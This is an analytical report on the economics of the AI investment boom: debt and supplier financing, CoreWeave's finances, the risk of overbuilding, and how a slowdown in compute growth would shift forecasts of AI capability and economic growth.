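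The telecoms boom rested on many companies' mistaken belief that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which is more than 12-fold growth a year. Traffic was actually doubling about once a year, so a company that planned three years ahead on the false figure would have expected almost 250 times as much traffic as it got. WorldCom and Global Crossing, two of the largest builders, went bankrupt in 2002. Global Crossing had once been worth almost $50 billion, but its new owner paid about $250 million for a 61.5% stake.

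The cables still worked, though, and a few years later internet video companies could use them to send films cheaply. Britain's railways also outlasted the boom that funded them. Companies never built about a third of the lines Parliament authorised during the boom, but the network grew to about 6,000 miles by 1850, and passenger numbers more than doubled in five years.

All five of these booms ended badly, but little has been written about industries that expanded quickly and then found enough customers. Chancellor, who edited the book for Marathon, admits that it leaves out the firm's worst predictions. He also cites a broader study in the *Journal of Finance*, which found that shares of companies that had expanded their assets fastest did worse than others for up to five years afterwards. This suggests that investors are often too optimistic about expansion, though a company can disappoint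 its shareholders without causing a glut.

One of Chancellor's comparisons is encouraging for AI investors. House prices soared in the 2000s in America, Spain, Ireland, Britain and Australia. At the peak, America had about five years' worth of surplus new homes, and Spain and Ireland had about 15 years' worth. Strict rules stopped British and Australian builders from adding many homes, and prices there recovered quickly after the financial crisis.

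Grid queues and chip shortages may protect AI companies from overbuilding by limiting how much they can build. But queues can also make projects finish at the same time. Several memory plants, an extra TSMC factory and the first new power allocations in Texas should all become available around 2028, to meet demand that companies forecast in 2025 and 2026.

### Debt, leases and guarantees

A boom does more damage when companies fund it with borrowed money. If a project disappoints, shareholders own something worth less, but lenders are still owed their payments and can force a company to sell its assets when few buyers want them.

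AI companies have borrowed much more since 2025. In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said that the boom relied mainly on shareholders' money and that a correction would not necessarily spread to the financial system, according to Realtid's *IMF*. In April 2026 the IMF still said that an AI slowdown would probably have a modest effect on financial stability. In October 2026 IMF deputy director Athanasios Vamvakidis told reporters that a correction "will affect the real economy", according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*.

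The IMF calculates that hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, now issue 10% of the world's investment-grade corporate and other bonds, up from less than 1% in 2024. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England estimates AI-related bonds at about 8% of the bonds issued by investment-grade companies, or more than $305 billion in 2026. That is more than twice the 2025 amount.

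Bonds are only part of what these companies owe. The Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' potential exposure at slightly over $4 trillion, including leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). That is about five and a half years of the four largest companies' current operating cash flow. Not all of this is money at risk, because it includes chips and buildings that the companies will probably want, and guarantees that cost nothing unless somebody else defaults. However, many of the payments are due whether or not AI revenue arrives.

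The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 concludes that AI financing makes stress in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. It also suggests that AI companies' demand for capital may be raising interest rates around the world. If so, AI companies are making funding more expensive for themselves and other borrowers.

Investors have borrowed as well. Since 2024, hedge funds' gross share positions and related borrowing have risen from 10% to about 15% of advanced economies' output, according to Realtid. In July 2026 the hedge fund Situational Awareness, founded by the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, lost money on concentrated bets on AI shares. Its lenders demanded more collateral, and it had to sell. Forced sales like these push prices down further, which can lead lenders to demand more collateral from other funds.

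### Suppliers that pay their customers to buy

Some of the demand for AI hardware comes from companies that the sellers have funded. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, count 14 such deals since 2023. The funded companies received about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in exchange for commitments to provide $1.4 trillion in future revenue. Even if they spend all the funding on these commitments, they still have to find $450 billion elsewhere and repay the debt.

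If a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory that spends it all on the chip maker's products, the chip maker's sales rise by $10 billion, but it has in effect swapped chips for shares in the laboratory. This may be an excellent deal if the laboratory succeeds. If the laboratory fails, the chip maker has given its chips away and loses a customer whose future orders it was counting on. This happened to the telephone equipment makers Lucent and Nortel around 2001, when phone companies that had bought from them on credit went bankrupt.

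Supplier financing makes reported sales a worse measure of what users will eventually pay for, but it doesn't prove there is a bubble. Chip makers know the technology better than most banks, and a laboratory such as OpenAI has real customers. Nvidia also backs other companies' obligations, and Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) describes fears of a "Bank of Nvidia" behind much of the industry. The Bank of England reports that some private credit funds have become choosier about data centres.

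In November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman warned that several chip makers may be counting on the same orders from OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others, according to Fakti. If a laboratory can install 10 GW of hardware and three suppliers each plan to sell it 5 GW, the suppliers will together build 50% too much, though each plan looks reasonable on its own. Developers in Texas create the same problem when they request several grid connections for one data centre.

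Altman's warning deserves some weight because OpenAI would benefit from a glut of chips. He may also have wanted to prepare suppliers for smaller orders. He was warning of a future glut, and said that supply was still short of current demand.

### CoreWeave

The strain is easiest to see at CoreWeave, which buys AI chips largely with borrowed money and rents them out. CoreWeave (2026) reported revenue of $3.66 billion for the third quarter, 168% more than a year earlier. Its operating income was $207 million, but it paid $846 million in interest and lost $709 million overall. It expects to pay more than $1 billion in interest in the fourth quarter.

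CoreWeave's debt is close to $47 billion, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026), and it pays average interest of about 7% a year. New borrowing would cost much more, since yields on some of its bonds recently passed 16%, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave raises forecast after 168% revenue growth* (2026). If it had to refinance all its debt at 16%, interest would be about $7.5 billion a year, more than a third of its expected annualized revenue at the end of 2026.

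CoreWeave has therefore changed how it raises money. Its finance chief ruled out more unsecured borrowing by the parent company through 2027 at current yields. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, expects customer prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia to fund most of its spending in 2027. That would make CoreWeave depend even more on the circular arrangements that worry the IMF.

CoreWeave's contracts should bring in $132.5 billion, and its chief executive, Michael Intrator, says he could sell all of its capacity immediately. Its situation is quite different from that of telecoms companies in 2001, which had cables that nobody wanted to use.

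CoreWeave depends on a few large customers that might be unable to pay. Two customers provided about 77% of its revenue in 2024, according to a copy of its annual report in *Primary documents*. In November 2025 it also owed landlords $34 billion on leases that had not yet started, according to Fortune (2025).

### How long AI chips last

CoreWeave's results depend heavily on how long its chips remain useful. Depreciation, which spreads the cost of a server over its expected life, was about $1.9 billion for the quarter and reduced adjusted earnings from $2.26 billion to $0.38 billion. If that figure assumes a life of six years but the equipment earns money for only four, depreciation should be 50% higher, which would turn the $0.38 billion profit into a loss of about $0.56 billion.

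The same assumption about how long hardware lasts affects much larger companies. On the split assumed earlier, servers and network equipment make up about $471 billion of the four largest companies' planned capex for 2026. Depreciation on that equipment is $79 billion a year if it is spread over six years and $118 billion a year if it is spread over four. Amazon shortened the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five in 2025 because AI technology was changing so quickly.

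Recent rental prices support the longer estimate. CoreWeave reports that rents for Nvidia's Ampere and Hopper chips rose by 30% to 50% in one quarter. Nvidia introduced Ampere in 2020, so customers were paying more for six-year-old technology. But CoreWeave has an interest in this conclusion because it owns many of these chips, and almost any chip is valuable during a shortage.

Old chips would lose value much faster in a glut. If performance per watt improves by 25% a year, as it did in the supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues studied, a six-year-old chip uses almost four times as much electricity as a new one for the same work. Old chips would therefore be among the first that owners switch off when there is more capacity than customers need.

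Although chips have short lifetimes, retirements reduce a glut slowly at first because most of the chips are new after a boom. If the stock has been growing by 50% a year and chips last six years, about 5% of them reach the end of their lives in the first year after purchases stop, and 7% in the second. In the earlier example, these retirements would shorten the wait for demand to catch up from about two and a half years to a little under two.

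### The sell-off of November 2026

AI shares fell heavily in November. Nvidia's fell to $124.50 on 20 November, about half their highest price of the previous year, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had stepped down on 12 November, so doubts about AI were not the only cause. He returned on 23 November and the shares jumped, but lost most of the gain within two days. Bomey (2026) points out in *The economy is hot, but stocks are not* that the American economy remained strong.

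Rising interest rates probably contributed to the stress in AI shares. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive and reduce what investors will pay today for profits that may arrive in ten years. Krishna Guha of the investment bank Evercore ISI doubts that the Federal Reserve caused most of the stress, but he thinks it is no coincidence that it came while the Fed was raising rates.

The Bank of England found that the damage had not spread far. Major share indices had fallen by about 4% to 6% in three months, but valuations still looked "stretched" on some measures, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. Computing power was still scarce and rents were rising. A bust in these conditions would start with a lack of money, and data centres would fall idle later, once AI companies could no longer afford their contracts.

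### Would a bust slow AI?

A collapse in funding would reduce purchases of new hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power has been growing 2.3-fold a year, which would mean that more than half of it is less than a year old. If purchases fell by half, the stock would still grow by 28% in the next year. After two years of purchases at that level, it would be about 1.6 times its original size, compared with 5.3 times on the earlier trend, a delay of almost a year and a half.

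The delay could last longer than the bust. Chip and memory makers would cancel factories, as memory makers did in 2023, and would need several years to catch up when orders returned. Unprofitable laboratories would suffer sooner. OpenAI has large reserves, but it would presumably cut spending long before they ran out.

Some people doubt that a bust would slow AI much, because existing hardware would become cheap. Once an owner has paid for a data centre, renting it out at any price above its running costs is better than leaving it idle. On the earlier estimates for a 1 GW site, electricity is only about 4% to 11% of the total yearly cost. Even allowing for staff and repairs, rents could fall by 80% or more before owners switched the chips off.

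A laboratory with money could benefit greatly from overbuilding. OpenAI and Anthropic had 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they rented all of the 36% of capacity that stands idle in the overbuilding example, their computing power would roughly triple without anyone making another chip. Google could probably afford to do the same. The largest training runs might therefore keep growing for a year or two while the industry as a whole stagnated.

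An AI investment bust would leave behind less of lasting value than the fibre-optic cables left by the telecoms bust of 2001. The fibre lasts for decades, and engineers could raise its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end, whereas AI chips become outdated within a few years. Data-centre buildings and grid connections last much longer than the chips, and they are among the hardest things to obtain. Someone who bought them after a bust could install new chips much faster than a developer starting from scratch.

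How much a bust would slow AI progress depends on its cause. The IMF sees growing evidence that AI may need less investment than companies expected, and that its economic benefits may be smaller. If developers learn to produce the same capability with a tenth of the hardware, investors could lose a lot of money while AI progress hardly slows. If customers find that AI is not worth much to them, laboratories will have little reason to use even very cheap chips. A bust caused by high interest rates falls between these cases, and seems the most likely to cause a delay of a couple of years followed by recovery.

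### Effects on the wider economy

A bust would also reduce ordinary economic growth. The four largest companies' capital spending equals about 2.3% of American output, so cutting it by half would remove spending worth a little over 1% of output. Part of that loss would fall on Taiwan and South Korea, which supply many of the chips, so the direct loss to America would be smaller. Households that own AI shares would also feel poorer and spend less.

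Banks would probably withstand a downturn that began with an AI slowdown and trouble in bond markets. In an IMF stress test of this scenario, they kept enough capital overall, but banks with 22% of global banking assets ended up weak, compared with 18% in the 2025 test, according to MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. Governments would have less room to help than in earlier crises because their debts are high and borrowing has become more expensive.

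The telecoms bust is a mildly reassuring precedent, because the American recession of 2001 was short and shallow. But that bust did not coincide with high public debt and rising interest rates.

### Why fear of a glut can prolong a shortage

Memory makers can reasonably hesitate to expand even when they could sell everything they make. Suppose a new memory plant costs $10 billion and will earn $18 billion in today's money if the boom continues, but only $4 billion if it ends. The plant is worth building only if the chance of a continued boom is above 43%. A memory maker might well put the chance lower than its customers do, particularly if it suspects they have ordered the same chips from several suppliers. If it builds less for that reason, the shortage lasts longer, and customers have even more reason to place duplicate orders.

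If a customer shares the risk by paying a $2 billion deposit that the supplier keeps in a bust, the chance of a continued boom only has to exceed 33% for the investment to be worthwhile. SK hynix's five-year agreements partly work this way. Their value depends on whether customers can keep paying, which is hardest to judge when the customers are the laboratories that want the most memory.

Suppliers may also want to wait because scarcity keeps prices high. If a manufacturer with a large share of the market raises its output by 10% and this lowers the price by 15%, its revenue falls by more than 6%. With an operating margin of 80%, SK hynix has little financial need to hurry. Competition weakens this incentive, because a manufacturer that waits may lose sales to one that expands, but only three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory.

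In VGC's *‘F***ing annoying’* (2026), Altman says he has been arguing "for a long time" for more memory production. He has also warned that chip makers may be counting the same orders more than once, which gives them a reason to be careful. He could be right on both points, since memory is scarce now but a plant started today will not sell much before 2029.

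## What slower growth in computing power would do to capability forecasts

Shortages of electricity, chips and money limit how much computing power AI developers can buy. To forecast capabilities under these limits, researchers first estimate how much computing power will be available for training, then how much less capable the models will be. The second estimate is harder because nobody knows how much of the shortfall better methods can make up.

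### How large a training run could be in 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow by 2030. The table gives the results as multiples of the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which took about 2 × 10^25 operations. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model reads. Latency limits training runs because many steps have to wait for earlier ones to finish, however many chips a company has.

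| Limit | Expected supply in 2030 | Largest training run (GPT-4 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 500–15,000 |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 1,000–100,000 |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20–400 million Nvidia H100s | 5,000–250,000 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 3,000–10 million |
| Latency | Not applicable | 150,000–5 million |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030 if someone paid hundreds of billions of dollars for it. It expected power to be the first limit and chips the next.

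The power estimate started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in 72 days on 16,000 chips that needed 27 MW. The 2030 run would take 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to halve the power needed again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or about 6 GW.

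Power for AI has grown faster than the study projected. Using utilities' plans and other growth forecasts, it estimated that all American AI data centres would have about 30 GW of power in 2030. By May 2026, Epoch AI was citing outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5–6 GW by the end of 2026.

In *AI in 2030*, its 2025 update, Epoch AI projected a largest training run of about 10^29 operations, or 5,000 times GPT-4's, and again found no limit that would clearly prevent it. But it expected that developers might use up the public stock of human-written text before 2027 and would then need images, video and synthetic data, which is generated by AI models. Epoch AI thinks these will suffice until 2030, though it is unsure how widely synthetic data will help.

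Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in the *International AI Safety Report* that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without reaching hard limits. They calculate that it would grow about 3,000-fold if the recent trend of fivefold growth a year continued. The lower figure already allows for a considerable slowdown, since 125-fold growth over five years is 2.6-fold a year. They found little agreement among experts on whether AI progress will stall, slow, continue or accelerate.

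### Why training runs will stop getting longer

A developer can also increase training compute by training on the same chips for longer. Epoch AI estimates that training runs for the largest language models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

This can't continue for long, because chips and methods improve while a run is under way. A company that waits can start with better ones and may finish with a better model on the same day. Suppose that chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g. A run that lasts T years and ends on a fixed date must start T years earlier, with chips and methods that are worse by a factor of e^(−gT). Its effective compute is therefore proportional to:

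T · e^(−gT)

The best length for a training run is 1/g years, where g is the combined, continuously compounded annual growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and chips' performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year and performance per dollar 1.35-fold, so g is ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If runs keep lengthening at the recent pace, they will reach this limit around May 2027, though Epoch AI's range is August 2025 to September 2029.

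If training runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow 3.2-fold a year instead of the previous 4.5-fold, unless developers added chips faster. Runs may already have stopped getting longer, since *AI in 2030* mentions reports that leading runs had settled at about two months. If they stay that short, the 2024 study's 10,000-fold increase over GPT-4 would require about 17 GW of power instead of 6 GW.

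Slower progress would give developers a reason to train models for longer, which would offset part of the slowdown. If algorithmic efficiency grew only 1.7-fold a year, the best length for a training run would be about 14 months.

### From computing power to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated what a compute slowdown would do to METR's time horizon. Their model has two equations:

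Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt = k · A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the time horizon at 50% success, C is the compute used for training, E is the compute used for experiments, and A is algorithmic efficiency. F is the function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation is a standard economic model of research, in which k, λ and β are positive constants. More experiments speed up progress, and a larger β means improvements become harder to find as methods get better.

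Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, k · E^λ / A^β. If efficiency grows too fast for the supply of experiments, the denominator outgrows the numerator and progress slows. If it grows too slowly, progress speeds up. It settles at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute:

g_A = (λ/β) · g_E

Here g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so fourfold growth means g = 1.39. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate g, the time horizon grows at:

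g_Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g

The coefficient γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant because the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. If γ is constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Suppose growth in compute slows from 4.5-fold a year to 2.1-fold. The natural logarithms of these factors are 1.50 and 0.74, so the exponential growth rate roughly halves. A horizon that doubled every 7 months would then double every 14.

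Much of this effect comes from the assumption that algorithmic progress also slows. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year regardless of what happened to compute, the doubling time would rise from 7 months to only about 10.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's forecasts of its computing costs, as reported in September 2025. Under these forecasts, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. In the model, an AI system that completes month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. A system that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the old trend suggests.

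The delay is longer at 80% because more of the doublings come after the slowdown. For example, a system with a 12-hour horizon needs 3.8 more doublings to reach a month of work, or about 167 hours. If each doubling takes 7 extra months, the system reaches a month 27 months late. If its 80% horizon is a fifth as long, that horizon needs 6.1 doublings and reaches a month 43 months late.

### Evidence for the model

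If γ is constant, models built with the same methods but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line on a plot of log horizon against log training compute. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two model families that come in several sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks. A single slope explained 91% of the variation left after they allowed for differences between families and benchmarks, and 95% when they also corrected for how efficiently each model had used its training compute.

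The slope was about 0.45, so doubling effective compute lengthens the horizon by 37%. Whitfill and colleagues take λ/β to be about 0.95. With compute growing fourfold a year, these values give a horizon doubling time of 6.8 months, close to the observed seven months.

However, this evidence comes from only two model families, and the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. If that flattening is real, a slowdown in computing power would delay capabilities more than the main forecast suggests. In a version of the forecasting model with diminishing returns, the slowdown delays the one-week horizon at 50% success by seven years instead of two.

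Adding human researchers to the model changes the effect of halving compute growth only slightly, from a 50% reduction in horizon growth to about 45%. The result would change much more if AI systems could speed up research without more compute, a possibility that the model excludes by assumption.

Whitfill and colleagues also use the model to estimate past growth in algorithmic efficiency. Their central estimate of 3.5-fold a year matches earlier research, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold. Because past progress is so uncertain, the seven-year figure is better understood as an illustration than as a precise prediction.

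### Better algorithms may need larger training runs

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, more compute lets researchers run more experiments and so discover better methods. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found another connection: some of the most important methods save more compute in larger training runs.

Researchers tried to explain an estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed individual improvements from a small modern model, they found that most had raised its efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, all the improvements they tested made a small model only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that language researchers commonly used before 2017.

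They then trained LSTMs and transformers, the networks behind today's language models, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a fairly high error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. In the scaling law, this means that the transformer has a larger exponent a, and its advantage grows with compute:

compute saving ∝ C^(1 − a_LSTM / a_transformer)

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the scale of 2023 training runs and could explain a 3,360-fold improvement. Measured logarithmically, 88% of it came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more at larger scales. For a training run of only 10^16 operations, the total improvement could be as little as 20-fold.

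Past algorithmic progress is a poor guide to progress during a compute slowdown. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of modern transformers relative to LSTMs would rise by 63% a year even without new inventions, because compute was growing 4.1-fold a year. By the same relationship, it would rise by only 29% a year if compute grew 2.1-fold. A forecaster who lowers compute growth but keeps the old rate of algorithmic progress is therefore still counting some gains that depended on the faster compute growth.

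The size of this effect is uncertain. The transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, tiny by 2023 standards, so the results have to be extrapolated a long way, and a small error in the LSTM's exponent makes a large difference. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, found that changes in scaling exponents contributed very little. But it fitted curves to published results from many models, while Gundlach and colleagues varied the method and the scale themselves. Their experiments are better evidence that the advantage grows with scale than of how large it becomes.

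*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but offers another explanation. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large runs because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at a fixed scale. They have had little reason to do so until now, so the historical record is weak evidence of how well they would succeed.

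Researchers at laboratories that are short of compute may also discard a method that helps only at large scale, because it can look useless in a small experiment.

### How the forecast has fared

AI systems have improved faster than the seven-month doubling trend that Whitfill and colleagues extended. If the horizon now doubles every four months, their model implies that compute growth has risen from fourfold to about 11-fold a year. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute still grew only about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, so something other than total compute must have sped up progress.

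One possible explanation for the faster doubling is the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by rewarding correct answers and which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this change was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Using Whitfill and colleagues' slope, a tenfold increase lengthens the horizon 2.8-fold, or by 1.5 doublings. From the start of 2024 to February 2026, a four-month doubling time gives about 2.7 more doublings than a seven-month one. By this rough calculation, reasoning models could explain more than half of the difference.

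If so, part of the recent speed-up was a one-time gain, and progress may slow again even before growth in compute does. METR's study of Anthropic suggests the opposite, since it attributed most of a later speed-up to the use of AI in research, an effect that Whitfill and colleagues left out.

Developers can also make a finished model more capable by using more compute on each task. Epoch AI suggests that this can replace a similar increase in training compute. It is useful for a few valuable tasks, but doing it for every task would be expensive. Running models for users and other purposes already takes 60–80% of developers' compute. If that share is 70%, using ten times as much on every task would multiply their total compute needs by about seven. Greater efficiency helps. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing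 capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Growth in computing power has not yet slowed at the leading laboratories. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The model's main prediction, that horizons will grow more slowly when compute does, is therefore still untested.

However, the dates in the forecast already look too late. If the horizon doubled only every 14 months from the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it would reach one month in the middle of 2030, three years earlier than in Whitfill and colleagues' slowdown forecast. Starting from either end of METR's wide confidence interval for that model gives dates from late 2027 to early 2032. Progress before a slowdown matters a great deal because each doubling takes less time then than it would afterwards.

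OpenAI's larger spending plans help for the same reason. Twice as much compute on every future date would lengthen the horizon by a little under one doubling. If the horizon doubles every 14 months, that would bring each milestone forward by about a year. It would not change the growth rate once spending levelled off.

### The case for a long slowdown after 2028

*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay that appeared on the online forum LessWrong by May 2025, predicts a much longer slowdown. It follows the largest training systems from the one OpenAI used for GPT-4:

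| Year | Training system | Operations in one training run | Cost of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips | 2 × 10^25 | Not given |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 3 × 10^26 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 4 × 10^27 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | Projected from the trend | 5 × 10^28 | $140 billion |

The 2026 row describes OpenAI's Abilene campus, which was probably completed on schedule. The next step would cost about $770 billion in 2030, which, according to the essay, is impossible unless AI has been an enormous commercial success by then.

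If spending on the largest system stops growing, its computing power can grow only as fast as chips' performance per dollar, about 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.55-fold. The systems of 2028 would have about 2,000 times the computing power of those of 2022, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years, until about 2050. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, this slowdown would lengthen the doubling time from seven months to about 26.

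The 2050 date depends heavily on spending staying flat. If spending grew by 20% a year after 2028, the next 2,000-fold increase in computing power would take about 15 years. A commenter who expects chip production to keep growing estimates that computing power will grow 1.56-fold a year, which gives 17 years. Cheaper chips would help less. Removing all the avoidable profit from their price would save less than three years, according to a reply in the same discussion.

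The essay also argues that more data or better training probably can't make up for the missing compute. Many leading models use only part of their network for each token, which saves compute but requires more text. A model of this kind trained at Abilene might ideally use 400 trillion tokens, while the largest disclosed datasets contained about 40 trillion. Developers can repeat a text about five times with little loss, but that would supply only half of the 400 trillion, and a 2028 model would ideally use 1,400 trillion.

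The essay cites an experiment in which models given reasoning training did better than their base models with a few attempts at each problem, but worse once both had many (somewhere between 8 and 400). This suggests that the training made models better at using abilities they already had, without adding many new ones. The horizon has since grown from about 40 minutes for o1 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That growth is hard to explain if reasoning training can add almost nothing, but it doesn't settle the question, because developers also improved the underlying models.

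Even if the essay is right about compute, slower compute growth may take a while to affect capabilities. Another commenter expects obviously slower progress only around 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to make full use of the hardware they have. That commenter guesses that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, the pace of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. Whitfill and colleagues assume an adjustment within months. A longer lag would delay the slowdown's effects, so some of their milestones would come earlier.

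### Forecasts that allow for automated research

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes both slower growth in computing power and AI's contribution to research. It puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did. Much of the change comes from a lower estimate of how much AI will speed up research before that point, so slower growth in computing power is not the main reason for the later date.

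Compute still affects the range of forecast dates. According to a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog, compute and the number of human researchers in the model grow more slowly over time. If AI does not automate coding while both are growing fast, the remaining progress takes longer. The model therefore assigns a fair amount of probability to dates well after its central estimate.

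METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) simplifies the AI Futures model and makes deliberately conservative assumptions about automation. If compute and algorithms keep advancing at today's rates, its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. A slowdown beginning in 2028 would probably push that date back. The length of the delay would depend on whether AI researchers can do without some of the experiments that human researchers need.

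The forecasts in the table measure different things, so their dates are not directly comparable.

| Forecast | Compute path | Can algorithms advance without more compute? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 study | About fourfold a year to 2030 | Not modelled | A run 10,000 times GPT-4's by 2030 |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | Four- to fivefold a year to 2030 | Probably not much | A run about 5,000 times GPT-4's by 2030 |
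| METR's seven-month trend, extended | Past growth continues | Not separated from compute | One-month horizon at 50% success in 2029 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | OpenAI's 2025 forecast, with slower growth from about 2028 | No | One-month horizon in 2033 at 50% success; seven years behind trend at 80% |
| *Slowdown After 2028* | 3.55-fold a year to 2028, then 1.4-fold | Not modelled, but doubts that reasoning training adds much | The next 2,000-fold increase in compute takes until about 2050 |
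| AI Futures Project | Growth slows further into the future | Partly, as AI takes over research work | Full automation of coding three to five years later than in its previous model |
| METR, simpler model | Current growth continues | Not tested; current progress continues | More than 99% of AI research automated in late 2032 |

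## Human work that stays scarce in the wider economy

Even if AI can do most office work in the early 2030s, the economy may not grow much faster, because hospitals would still need nurses and building sites would still need electricians. As office work became cheaper, people would spend a larger share of their income on nursing and building, so slow progress in those jobs would increasingly limit growth across the economy.

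### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described how work can get more expensive when its productivity barely rises. A haircut takes about as long now as it did then, while a factory worker produces far more in an hour. Barbers' wages have to keep up with factory wages, or few people would become barbers, so haircuts get more expensive compared with factory goods. If people keep buying haircuts, barbers take a growing share of spending. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, an essay from about 2023, cites the same pattern in televisions and food, which became cheap, and in healthcare and education, which did not.

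Overall growth is an average of the growth rates of different sectors, weighted by their shares of spending:

g = s · g_fast + (1 − s) · g_slow

Suppose productivity grows by 10% a year in one half of the economy and 1% in the other, and the elasticity of substitution σ between their products is 0.5. Overall growth starts at 5.5%. After 20 years, the fast sector's products have become so cheap that they account for only 30% of spending, and overall growth is 3.7%. After 50 years, they account for 11% and growth is 2%, although the fast sector is still improving by 10% a year. If σ were above 1, people would buy so much more of the cheaper products that their share of spending would rise, and growth would speed up.

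Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2019, arguing that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve" (quoted in The Gradient). Economists call such tasks weak links. Research has them too, so automating most of it may not be enough for explosive growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones found that growth could explode if AI automated every task in both production and research.

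Computers have become cheap and now earn a smaller share of income. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, measured information technology's share of American business income. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s.

AI may reverse the decline, but these data came out in 2024 and miss most of the investment boom. If the four largest companies' capital spending grows by 40% in 2027, their spending from 2025 to 2027 has to earn about $410 billion a year, on the assumptions used earlier for data centres. That is 1.2% of American output, enough to bring the share back to about 4.2% if all the data centres were in America. This rise would not prove that σ is above 1, because the share also rises when computers take over new tasks.

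### What unlimited software would be worth

Jones and Tonetti, two economists at Stanford, calculate how much output would rise if one group of tasks became unlimited and everything else stayed the same. The calculation starts from the CES formula, with X for the automated tasks and Z for the rest:

Y^ρ = a · X^ρ + (1 − a) · Z^ρ, with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

In a competitive market, each group's share of total costs equals its share of the right-hand side. If the automated tasks have cost share s, the other tasks account for (1 − s) · Y^ρ. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so X^ρ shrinks to zero as X grows without limit. Only the other tasks' term remains:

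Y_new^ρ = (1 − s) · Y_old^ρ

Raising both sides to the power 1/ρ gives the increase in output:

Y_new / Y_old = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

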